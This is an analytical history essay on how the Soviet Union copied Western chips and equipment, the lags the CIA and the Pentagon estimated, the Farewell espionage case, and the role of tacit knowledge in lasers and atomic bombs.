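A copyist starts by opening the package to expose a sliver of silicon a few millimetres across. Shirriff (2020), in *Looking inside a vintage Soviet TTL logic integrated circuit*, describes doing this with a 1984 chip of the type used in a clock from a Soyuz spacecraft. The metal wiring looked white, and the silicon looked pink, purple or green depending on its doping, the impurities added to change how it conducts. A resistor was a long, narrow doped strip, and a transistor was a set of nested doped regions. By following the metal from part to part, Shirriff could draw the full circuit. Malin's department did the same with the SN51 and turned the results into working drawings.

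The drawings give the shape of every layer. To make the chip, a 1960s plant grew a thin film of oxide on a silicon wafer and opened windows in it by lithography, shining light through a patterned mask. It then put the wafer in a furnace with a vapour containing an impurity, whose atoms diffused into the silicon through the windows. The plant repeated these steps with a new mask for each layer, then added the metal wiring.

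A copyist can learn very little from a finished chip about how to run the furnace. Suppose a plant diffuses one impurity 3 micrometres deep and then a second one 2 micrometres deep into the same spot. The layer between those two depths, called the base, is 1 micrometre thick, and the transistor's performance depends heavily on that thickness. If the second impurity goes 10% too deep, the base is 20% too thin. A copyist can cut the original open and measure the depths, but must still find the temperatures and times that reproduce them in a different furnace.

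The order of the steps matters too, because each later heating drives the earlier impurities deeper. The plant has to make its first layers shallower than their final depth by the right amount, but the finished chip shows only the final depth. A mask traced exactly from the chip would also print features that are too large, because etching widens each window and impurities spread sideways under its edges.

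Purity is even harder to copy, because traces of the wrong element in the silicon, water or chemicals can make a chip fail. CoCom restricted materials and instruments as well as chips, so Soviet industry had to develop its own. By 1966 the Zelenograd plant Elma was making fifteen special materials, and its neighbour Elion was making twenty types of equipment. According to Malashevich and Malashevich, very few foreign samples got through, and exact copies were impossible because Soviet materials and machines were different. The designers of Tropa, an early family of circuits, had only photographs of IBM's circuits.

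Small error rates compound over the many steps of making a chip. If a process has 300 operations and an error in any of them ruins the chip, a 99% success rate at each operation leaves about 5% of the chips working (0.99^300). A 99.9% success rate leaves 74%. Real operations are not equally delicate, but the calculation shows how a factory could be good at every step and still throw away most of its chips.

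### From logic chips to microprocessors

After the SN51, Soviet industry modelled its chips on Texas Instruments' 7400 series, a large range of logic chips that became a worldwide standard. The Soviet equivalent was the 155 series. Hackaday's *TTL and CMOS Logic ICs* (2021) attributes the many compatible Soviet chips to a large effort to copy Western technology and import machinery illegally. Because the chips were compatible, Soviet engineers could work from Western circuit designs. They did not try to hide the source, and one Soviet handbook is titled *Integrated Circuits and Their Foreign Counterparts*.

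Soviet chips varied widely in how closely they copied Western ones. The counter chip in *Reverse engineering CMOS, illustrated with a vintage Soviet counter chip* (2024) is a copy of Motorola's MC14516B. But CPU Shack's *The History of Angstrem Memory IC's in the USSR* warns that when Soviet sources called a chip an "analogue" of a Western one, they usually meant that it was similar, and it might not be fully compatible. The chip Shirriff opened matched no Western model. Its designers had added two resistors to the silicon, which saved parts elsewhere on the circuit board, and had made two of the logic gates share inputs to free pins for the resistors. He also noticed a lot of wasted space on the chip and suspected that American firms had been under much more pressure to save it. The Soyuz clock needed more than 100 such chips, at a time when a single Western chip could run an alarm clock.

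Microprocessors, which put a computer's central processor on one chip or a few, followed the same pattern. The CIA identified 20 Soviet types in its 1985 assessment and thought that most were modeled on American chips. The best known is the K580, a version of Intel's 8080A. The agency described it as a close but inexact copy, because Soviet engineers adapted American designs to their own manufacturing processes. A few chips were Soviet designs. An American firm that received one of them, the K587, in 1978 concluded that the Soviets could design microprocessors themselves.

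The table lists the CIA's figures for how far Soviet copies lagged behind their American originals. It covers the nine copies the CIA could match to an original, in the order they appeared, followed by the agency's figures for memory and disks.

| Soviet product | First Soviet date | American model | American date | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K589 | 1977 | Intel 3002 | 1974 | 3 |
| K580 | 1978 | Intel 8080A | 1973 | 5 |
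| K581 | 1979 | General Instrument CP-1600 | 1975 | 4 |
| K582 | 1979 | Texas Instruments SBP-0400 | 1975 | 4 |
| K1804 | 1981 | AMD 2901 | 1975 | 6 |
| K1800 | 1982 | Motorola 10800 | 1975 | 7 |
| K1810 | 1983 | Intel 8086 | 1977 | 6 |
| Name unknown | 1983 | Intel 8085 | 1976 | 7 |
| Name unknown | 1983 | Intel 8088 | 1979 | 4 |
| Semiconductor memory (RAM) | – | – | – | 3 to 5 |
| High-performance disk drives | – | – | – | about 10 |

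The Soviet dates are the earliest references the analysts found, and the analysts believed all the chips were in at least limited production. Like the agency's lags for mainframes, the figures therefore measure the time to a first product and don't account for quality or quantity.

### Zelenograd's own dates

Zelenograd insiders Malashevich and Malashevich recall a much shorter lag, of zero to three years from 1964 to 1980. Their best evidence is memory chips. They write that Intel released a 4-kilobit chip in 1974 and the Zelenograd plant Angstrem followed in 1975. Intel reached 16 kilobits in 1977 and Angstrem in early 1978, and both had 64-kilobit chips on the market in 1979. They also recall that Motorola's experts tested a Soviet version of one of Motorola's chip families in the early 1970s and found it faster than the original.

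The American evidence suggests that these are the dates of early samples. In 1985 the CIA thought that the Soviets had probably reached sample production of the 64-kilobit chip by the early 1980s. The CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) reported that they were still working hard to raise its low yields. Both accounts can be right if Angstrem had a working copy in 1979 and Soviet plants then spent most of a decade trying to make it in volume. Malashevich and Malashevich themselves say that output was considerably behind that of other countries. Shirriff, citing CIA reports of 1974 and 1986, gives a lag of about nine years for integrated circuits overall, longer than the table shows for any single microprocessor.

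According to the 1987 paper, Soviet engineers needed at least three years, and slightly more in practice, to adapt an American chip and reach pilot production. By Malashevich and Malashevich's own dates, a new generation of American memory chips came out every two or three years. Engineers who waited for the American chip before starting would therefore always be at least one generation behind. To match Intel within a year, Angstrem's engineers must have begun before they had Intel's chip.

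### Why low output slowed learning

The CIA guessed that Soviet plants made 100 to 1,000 times fewer microprocessors than non-communist firms, which implies about 60,000 to 600,000 chips in 1983. If the plants spread that output evenly over the 20 types, they made between 3,000 and 30,000 of each. The 20 types also used at least seven manufacturing technologies. The CIA called this spread judicious because it let Soviet designers choose between speed, low power and resistance to radiation. It also gave the plants little practice with any one process.

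Small runs make it hard to find what is ruining the chips. Suppose a fault in one furnace spoils one chip in 500. In a run of 30,000 it spoils about 60, enough for engineers to see a pattern and trace it. In a run of 3,000 it spoils about six, which they can easily mistake for chance. A plant making millions will have already found that fault and moved on to rarer ones.

Low yields also made chips expensive, which kept demand down. Wellman (1989), in *A Chip in the Curtain*, quotes Yury Nesterikhin, the director of a Soviet institute in Novosibirsk, as saying that Soviet microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere. The CIA relayed an estimate that the Soviet industry could have made more than ten times as many chips in its existing buildings with American processes and equipment, so factory space was not the main problem.

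The planning system made learning harder still. Plant managers earned their bonuses by meeting output targets on time, so they preferred long runs with few changes to process experiments, which stopped the line. The state also never built enough mass-production capacity. Malashevich and Malashevich say planners made up the shortfall by loading orders onto Zelenograd's experimental plants, leaving them much less room to try new materials and processes. They date the start of the decline to this practice and say the gap was growing by about 1980.

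The armed forces felt the shortage less. Soviet weapon designers used new chips that were still in prototype production, whereas American designers usually waited for full-scale output. This gave the military the newest chips early, in the small numbers a weapons programme needs, and partly offset the lag. But the CIA thought the practice also made the circuits and processes harder to improve later.

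### A factory bought whole

If making chips is mostly a matter of process, one shortcut is to buy the process. The Soviets tried this with memory by ordering a Japanese plated-wire plant for Yerevan. In its first eighteen months there, the plant produced under 5% of its rated output.

Plated-wire memory stores each bit in a thin magnetic film on a wire. The CIA put its cost at about a dollar a bit, when most other kinds of memory cost pennies or less. The purchase made more sense than the price suggests, because plated wire keeps its data when the power fails and resists radiation and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. The United States used it in the guidance computers of its Polaris and Poseidon missiles, and nine of the seventeen space computer systems on a 1982 NASA list still used it.

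The contract gave the Soviets a plant with a higher rated capacity than any plated-wire plant in the maker's home country, because they had insisted on it, and enough documentation to build duplicates. But the plant had to run on poor Soviet metals, and all the memory it made in its first eighteen months could store only as much data as about 490 chips of 16 kilobits each. By mid-1980 the Soviets reportedly had adequate supplies of such chips.

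One plant's first eighteen months are weak evidence, since any new factory starts slowly, and a few million bits may have been enough for the military. The CIA still thought that complete plants or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. At Yerevan, though, the weak point was a material that the sellers had not supplied, so a buyer in that position would also have needed better domestic metals or continued imports.

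### Why copying got harder as circuits grew

The table suggests that the lag was growing. The four copies that appeared from 1977 to 1979 trailed their originals by an average of four years, and the five from 1981 to 1983 by an average of six. Nine pairs are weak evidence, and some of the delay may have been deliberate, since Soviet planners may not have wanted the K1804 and K1800, which followed designs from 1975, any sooner. But there are good technical reasons to expect the lag to grow.

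The simplest obstacle to copying a chip is the amount of tracing. Shirriff could follow the wiring of a chip with four logic gates by eye, but points out that nobody can do that with a modern chip. In 1985 the CIA estimated that a team of engineers and technicians would need one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor, whereas copying a program was a minor job even for a novice. Memory chips are easier to trace than processors of the same size because they repeat one small cell thousands of times, which may be why the Soviet lag in memory was shorter.

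American designers also learned to mislead copyists. CPU Shack's *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor* quotes an interview in which Masatoshi Shima, one of the designers of Zilog's Z80 microprocessor, recalled hiding six traps in the chip. At least one was a transistor that looked like an ordinary switch but had different doping, which can change a transistor's behavior without changing its appearance. Anyone who copied the visible layout exactly would get a chip that did not work properly and would have to find out why.

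Larger chips are also harder to make, even with perfect drawings. If flaws fall at random on a wafer, a bigger chip is more likely to contain one. A plant that gets 80% of its small chips to work can expect 0.8^4, or 41%, from chips four times the size, and 0.8^16, or under 3%, from chips sixteen times the size. A process that is good enough for simple logic can therefore yield very few working microprocessors.

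Soviet engineers got round this by splitting processors across several chips. In a bit-slice design, each chip handles a few bits of every number, so a flaw spoils only one chip. Four of the nine copies in the table are of this type, and the CIA was struck by how many Soviet microprocessors were. American firms made such chips too, usually for speed. The Soviets also used the method with slower technologies, where nobody in the West or Japan thought it worth the cost. The CIA attributed this to Soviet weakness in making large chips. Splitting processors allowed the Soviets to produce them, but single-chip versions were cheaper, smaller and more reliable.

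Designing big circuits and controlling the plants that make them also takes computers. The CIA listed the Soviet lag in computer-aided design and manufacturing among the causes of the lag in computers, and noted the irony that the lack of good computers was also holding back those tools.

Foreign chipmakers also kept releasing new designs while the Soviets copied older ones. When the K580 appeared in 1978, Intel had already released the 8085 and the 8086. In 1987 the CIA reported that the Soviets had begun series production of 256-kilobit memory chips while still struggling with yields on the previous generation. American and Japanese firms had been making 256-kilobit chips since 1984 or earlier.

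## What Soviet espionage and smuggling obtained, and what it was worth

To copy Western technology, Soviet engineers needed samples, manuals and production equipment, much of it under embargo. Two state programmes supplied them. One collected documents and single items for designers to study, and the other smuggled in factory equipment by the hundred. The fullest account of both is the US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an unclassified paper that relied heavily on Soviet records.

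### The VPK's shopping lists

The Soviet Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, brought together the heads of the main defence ministries and oversaw the development of all Soviet weapons. Design bureaus in twelve industries told it which Western documents and equipment they wanted. According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology*, the VPK ranked the requests by how badly a project needed the item and how many other projects could use it.

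An approved request, called a requirement, listed the item, the spending limit and the organisation responsible for getting it. Under one from the mid-1970s, the KGB was to obtain IBM's technical papers, dated 1974 or later, on three models of the System/370, the basis for Ryad-2. Another requirement, of the highest priority, was for samples of digital memory for cruise missiles, with a limit of 170,000 rubles. The VPK set aside about half a billion rubles a year for the whole programme.

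The KGB's scientific branch, Directorate T, had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad, where they were known as Line X. The GRU, or military intelligence, had no separate scientific branch, but most of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad had technical training. The GRU probably met ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the communications equipment industry, five times as many for the munitions and missile industries and twice as many for the radio industry. East European services worked for both. They faced fewer travel restrictions in some countries, and Western firms saw them as less of a threat.

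Much of the collecting was legal. About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that arrived each year were unclassified, and the VPK listed at least 35 scientific conferences as worth attending. The Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which collected mostly in the open, met about 20% of the requirements but only about 5% of those the Soviets considered most important. The intelligence services and their allies met about 90% of the most important ones, though they did not always need spies. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) relays a defector's remark that his East European service seldom had to recruit American scientists because the scientists were so talkative.

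Each year the ministries evaluated what they had received. The VPK added up the documents, the hardware, the requirements met and the rubles saved, and sent the totals to the head of the government and the party's Central Committee.

### What the collectors brought back

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and collectors met about a third of them. During the 1976–80 five-year plan they fully met more than 3,500 in total and brought back over 30,000 pieces of hardware and over 400,000 documents. Soviet industry used about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents to improve weapons and military equipment. The Soviets rated only 5% to 10% of the requirements they had met, or 175 to 350 in five years, as most significant to military research.

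The US Department of Defense took the two-thirds of requests that went unmet as a strong sign that export controls and counterintelligence were having an effect, though some of those requests may have been too expensive or too vague to meet. Gus Weiss, a National Security Council official who read the Soviet documents, wrote in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that Line X met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. Weiss counted only one collector while the Pentagon counted all of them, but part of the difference may also come from requests that were met in later years. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests each year and the rest stayed on the list, they would have met 70% of any year's requests after three years. In that case, controls would often have delayed an acquisition by a year or two without preventing it.

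The ministries credited the programme with saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs over the five years, while the VPK's fund for the same period was about 2.5 billion. The comparison is rough, because the VPK may not have spent the whole fund and the savings figure includes only some of the acquisitions. Even so, the recorded savings do not show that the programme paid for itself. Its main benefit may have been access to things that Soviet industry could not have developed at a reasonable cost.

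American officials quoted far larger sums. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (1984) reported "conservative" estimates, presented to Congress, that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union well over $100 billion in military research. The 1.4 billion rubles in savings that the VPK counted over five years were worth about $2.2 billion at the Pentagon's exchange rate for research. At that pace, saving $100 billion would have taken more than two centuries, although the VPK's count was incomplete.

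### Farewell, and who kept the score

The Soviet figures reached the West through Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel in Directorate T who evaluated what Line X collected. From the spring of 1981 until February 1982 he passed about 4,000 documents to French counterintelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981. Vetrov's spying ended after he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in circumstances that remain unclear, and the KGB executed him in 1983.

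The Pentagon's paper documents the contents of the Farewell papers, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest*, though it does not name Vetrov. Because Vetrov stopped passing documents in early 1982, his papers can support the figures for 1976–80 much better than those for later years. The Pentagon's estimate that collectors would meet more than 5,000 requirements in 1981–85 must be partly a projection, because the paper came out before that period ended.

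The National Academies panel also warned that the Soviet authors may have inflated their successes to impress their superiors. The ministries that requested the items also estimated the savings. Reporting a large saving helped a manager justify the next request and also benefited the KGB and GRU, so few people in the chain had any reason to report that an expensive stolen machine was useless. The US Department of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings but thought these estimates conservative. The estimates probably covered running costs such as salaries and left out capital costs.

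The claim that Western technology benefited more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year deserves similar caution. By the Pentagon's count, about a hundred projects a year changed their technical approach, several hundred were new, and more than a thousand skipped or shortened a stage of research. For several thousand others, the benefit was a higher "technical level", which could mean anything from a new design to a useful article.

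The Pentagon had its own interest in large numbers, since it was pressing allies and companies to tighten controls, but it probably did not write the paper. In covering letters released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told friendly recipients that they might recognise the graphics and style of the unnamed organisation that prepared it.

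### A radar and a chip tester

The Pentagon's best example of a successful theft is a set of documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. The Soviets estimated that the documents saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million rubles. Soviet designers wanted a radar that would let a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it, where echoes from the ground hide the target. The documents described, among other things, how to use the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of sorting an echo by frequency. Because a moving aircraft shifts the frequency of its echo, the radar can then separate it from the ground. The documents also prompted two long-term projects for a new air-to-air missile and helped the Soviets plan ways to jam the American radar.

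The documents were valuable because Soviet radar engineers already knew enough to use them. The documents showed which of many possible designs worked, which saved the engineers years of trying the others. But the five-year saving is the beneficiaries' own estimate, and the Pentagon's paper may count it twice. The paper also credits William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft who sold secrets to Polish intelligence, with advancing Soviet technology by about five years. Hughes made the F-18's radar, so the two entries may partly describe the same documents.

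The second example is a memory-chip tester made by Xincom, a part of the American firm Fairchild. It writes patterns of ones and zeros into a chip and reads them back to find faulty cells. The Soviet electronics ministry wanted one tester to copy and others to use on its production lines. The collectors obtained the machine, and Soviet engineers copied its design. The Pentagon says this saved several hundred man-years of development.

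This saved the work of designing a tester. A tester could help a plant work out why its chips were failing and correct the process, but it could not do either by itself. Soviet memory plants still had low yields in 1987.

The same paper reports that Western technology shortened research by up to two years on advanced projects and up to five on early ones, but that the basic time needed to field a new Soviet weapon "remains about the same". The Pentagon's explanation was that designers used the saved time to attempt more complicated weapons. Another possible explanation is that research was not what delayed the weapons. If a new fighter's engine takes ten years and its radar takes eight, finishing the radar five years early does not bring the fighter into service sooner. The ministries may also have exaggerated the savings. The paper provides no way to separate these explanations, but on its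 evidence, stolen designs did more to improve Soviet weapons than to speed up their delivery.

### Smuggling whole production lines

The second programme bought equipment in bulk. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran it together, usually through independent Western traders who worked for a fee or commission. The US Department of Defense counted more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods to the Soviet bloc. The traders set up front companies, falsified licences and moved shipments through several countries. They agreed most contracts in Moscow, so Soviet officials took little risk.

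The best-known trader was Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms. In 1983 he bought several large VAX computers, which chip designers used, and sent them through South Africa and West Germany to Sweden. According to a Pentagon official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized seven of the fifteen containers, and the rest got through.

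Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of it legally. The Pentagon itemised the illegal purchases made over two years in the early 1970s.

| Equipment | Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion furnaces | Adding impurities to silicon | 99 | 64 |
| Crystal pullers | Growing silicon crystals | 30 | 24 |
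| Mask aligners | Printing patterns on wafers | 10 | – |
| Photorepeaters and pattern generators | Making masks | – | 6 |
| Epitaxial reactors | Growing thin layers of silicon | – | 3 |
| Chip testers | Finding faulty chips | 3 | 1 |

Furnaces and crystal pullers made up 217 of the 240 machines. The list gives examples and may be incomplete, but it suggests that the early purchases added a lot of basic capacity and relatively little lithography. Settings also matter most for furnaces, and a finished chip does not show what settings were used.

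The Soviets bought materials and finished chips too. They imported hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon before the West restricted it in 1980, and smuggled it afterwards. The Pentagon thought as many as 100 million chips a year might be reaching the Soviet bloc illegally. That suggests many users found smuggled chips better or easier to get than Soviet ones.

The CIA's undated list *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* estimated that the acquired equipment and know-how could meet all of the Soviet military's needs for microelectronics, or half of the whole country's. If the estimate was right, smuggling could largely defeat the embargo for the armed forces while leaving civilian industry short. But the estimate was of what the equipment could produce, and Soviet plants often produced far less than their rated output.

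William Casey, the director of the CIA, went further in 1984, saying that the chip centre at Zelenograd had been equipped from scratch with Western technology and that all Soviet single-chip integrated circuits were copies of American designs. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the twenty types of equipment that Zelenograd's own plant was making by 1966. The K587, which an American firm had already judged to be a Soviet design, is evidence against the second.

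### Did the American lead really halve?

The Pentagon said the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and it credited smuggled equipment with most of the Soviet progress.

The 1985 figure has some support from a CIA estimate that March, which put the Soviet lag at four to six years in microprocessors and three to five in the main type of memory chip. But the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence if the CIA wrote both. The CIA also measured these lags from first deliveries, and said that counting production and quality would add at least several years to the lag in memory chips.

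The starting figure is much weaker. Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with technology exports, gave Congress almost the same account in 1984, but he dated the 10–12-year lead to the mid-1960s, a decade earlier. His figure covered computers as well as microelectronics, and it cannot describe chips alone because nobody had made one ten years before 1965. If Perle's date was right, the Soviets did some of their catching up before most of the smuggled equipment arrived.

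The dates of individual chips do not fit a lag of 10–12 years in the mid-1970s either. The Soviet microprocessors that appeared between 1977 and 1979 were only about four years behind their American models. For both to be right, the lag would have had to shrink by six to eight years almost at once. More likely, the Pentagon's earlier figure included quality and volume and the later one did not. If "several more years" means three, the 1985 lag counted the earlier way would be seven to nine years, and the Soviets would have gained about three years in the decade, not six.

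Measured by date of first delivery, the Soviet lag in microprocessors grew by about two years between the copies of the late 1970s and those of the early 1980s, while the equipment was arriving. In its March assessment, *Little Prospect for Catching Up*, the CIA expected the American lead to increase. The Pentagon's paper also predicted that the gap would widen as chips grew more complex.

At the time, a national intelligence estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West's overall, and as much as 15 years behind in some areas of computing. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reported that Western experts generally saw a lag of five to ten years or more in information technology. Soviet plants used the Western machines at every stage of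 production and would probably have been further behind without them. These figures cannot show how much further, so they do not support a claim that smuggling halved the West's lead.

### Faulty goods

Vetrov's papers included a list of items Line X still wanted. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to Casey that the United States supply altered versions of some of them that would seem genuine on arrival but fail later. Weiss thought the plan could still work if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything else they had stolen. Casey agreed, and the CIA, the Pentagon and the FBI carried out the plan with help from American companies.

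Weiss reports that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss helped to design the operation and described it in the CIA's journal. His account is good evidence that the operation took place but weaker evidence of how much damage it did, because he names no factory, counts no failures and had reason to be proud of the result. He also says that the Soviets never detected the operation. If so, it could not have caused the general distrust he had hoped for.

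One of Weiss's examples, that the Soviet space shuttle was a rejected NASA design, is doubtful. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, repeats it and adds that the shuttle never flew, but the shuttle made one uncrewed orbital flight in 1988. The Pentagon's paper says instead that unclassified NASA documents saved the Soviets years of shuttle research.

The most famous story about the operation is that it blew up a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. William Safire told it in a column that the Taipei Times (2004) carried, and Thomas Reed, a former member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, gave more detail in a memoir. In Reed's version, the CIA altered control software that the KGB was stealing from a Canadian company. After some months the software raised the pressure until the welds burst, causing what he called the largest non-nuclear explosion seen from space.

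Weiss's article mentions turbines on a pipeline but no software and no explosion. Oleson notes that the US government has never released anything to confirm Reed's account and that a former KGB official denied it. The scholar Thomas Rid found no press reports from 1982 that matched it. Versions of the story date the explosion anywhere from April to the end of October. The earlier dates hardly seem possible, since Weiss made his proposal in January, the first shipments followed some months later, and Reed said the software ran normally for four or five months. An autumn explosion would fit this timeline, but no independent evidence supports the story.

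The damage from Vetrov's list of names is easier to trace. He identified more than 200 Line X officers, and Western governments expelled or exposed about that many Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss says Line X's operations in Europe collapsed as a result. The smugglers were less vulnerable, because traders like Mueller met their customers in Moscow and seldom needed an officer in a Western embassy. The US Department of Defense thought stricter enforcement of trade controls might do more to stop the smugglers than catching spies. It reported in 1985 that the Soviets were sending more of the goods through Asia.

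## Tacit knowledge and how long other technologies took to copy

Soviet agents and officials brought home about 100,000 documents a year, yet new Soviet weapons took about as long to field as before. One possible reason is that engineers never write down much of what they know. The chemist Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and therefore copy and send. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, defines tacit knowledge without specifying whether it can't be written down or just hasn't been. The difference matters to an embargo, because a skill that can be written down can leak once somebody does so.

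In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis traces the idea of tacit knowledge to Polanyi's politics. Polanyi feared state planning of science and argued that officials could not direct a skill they could never possess. Historians later used the idea for different purposes. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, but builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of Lawrence's students. When the physicist Merle Tuve decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work.

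### Lasers built from published papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories as they tried to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure gives more power but tends to make the electrical discharge collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968, kept the laser secret for two years and announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed staff at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

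The laser was small and cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser.

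In a *Physics Today* Q&A, Collins gave an example of what the papers left out. The laser's circuit diagram showed a lead running from a large capacitor to the top electrode. Anyone working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead long. A longer lead has more inductance, meaning it resists sudden changes in current, and with too much inductance the laser would not work. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, whether or not they knew why that mattered.

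Written instructions could also overstate the precision required. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. Meanwhile, a British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

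Collins admitted that he had probably picked an unusually favourable case for showing the importance of tacit knowledge, a new field in which few researchers had learned the skills as students. Some of the knowledge also failed to spread because scientists kept it secret, not because it was tacit. One scientist told him that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". The delay was also short, since a British and a French laboratory built the more advanced version of the laser within six months of the Canadians. The study is good evidence that papers alone were not enough to build the laser, but it gives no reason to think that a skilled rival would need many years.

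### Copying the atomic bomb

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons, which states wanted far more badly. Their 1995 article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented the bomb. The version in MacKenzie's book *Knowing Machines* draws on interviews with American weapon designers and on the histories of national programmes.

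The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected its design to be easy. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. By 1945 the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Most of the relevant physics was known by 1943, and the hard work was engineering. The plutonium bomb used implosion, in which a shell of shaped explosives squeezes a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction begins. The staff had to cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, set them off at almost exactly the same instant and learn to mould plutonium, which nobody had handled in quantity before. In eighteen months they used more than 20,000 explosive castings in tests and rejected many more.

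Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. In the second half of 1945 a small Soviet team under Yuli Khariton received the documents and decided that a copy would be safer than its own design. It tested the copy in 1949. Khariton had asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not much reduced the experimental work, since his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. It did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had. Copying also saved little time on Ryad's software, which took about as long to adapt as IBM had taken to write it.

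More than twenty members of Britain's mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory. Britain still took five years, from 1947 to 1952, to copy the atomic bomb. None of the mission's members knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The explosive charges shrank unevenly in their casts, and the staff filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the core of the design because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

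The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb before Britain did, although a simple theory of tacit knowledge would predict the reverse, since the Soviet project had nobody from Los Alamos. Stalin gave the project top priority, while other parts of the British state were slow to release skilled staff and Britain had less to spend on making plutonium. MacKenzie's chronology below compares the five countries.

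| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Years after atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 |

All four followers took longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though each knew it could be done. Three of them then developed a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie concludes that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later weapons.

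The times in the table include more than design work, because every country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a closer test of design work alone, since it could use existing American stocks of material and Los Alamos's data. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, and one was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore was trying a new kind of core, so the failures are little evidence of how hard it would have been to copy an existing design.

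Stronger evidence comes from the United States, which could not make more of its own warhead material, code-named Fogbank, when it needed to. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that few records survived from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Remaking the material took ten years and more than $90 million. Better records might have helped, so the delay was not purely due to tacit knowledge, but the country had had the whole technology only a few years earlier.

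Dennis reviews much the same history and judges that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but makes it fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer.

### Know-how and machines

American officials had reached a similar view by the 1970s. In 1976 a panel under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, told the Pentagon that export controls should protect design and manufacturing know-how more than finished products. "Technology is not science and it is not products," the panel wrote, in a passage that *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes. A Soviet ministry that learned how to make computers could build its own instead of having to buy each one.

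The Pentagon then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas. This made the controls much wider, because civilian and military factories use the same know-how. The panel thought that even ordinary commercial computers should be controlled, since using them would prepare Soviet society to develop advanced technology.

*Selling the Russians the Rope?* (Gustafson 1981), a RAND report for the Pentagon's research agency, questioned how much the extra controls would achieve. It argued that the effect of a transfer depends mainly on whether the receiver can absorb the technology, spread it beyond a few showcase plants and build on it. Soviet industry learned well from foreign technology where it was already strong, mostly in military fields, and poorly where it lagged. The stolen F-18 radar documents fit this pattern.

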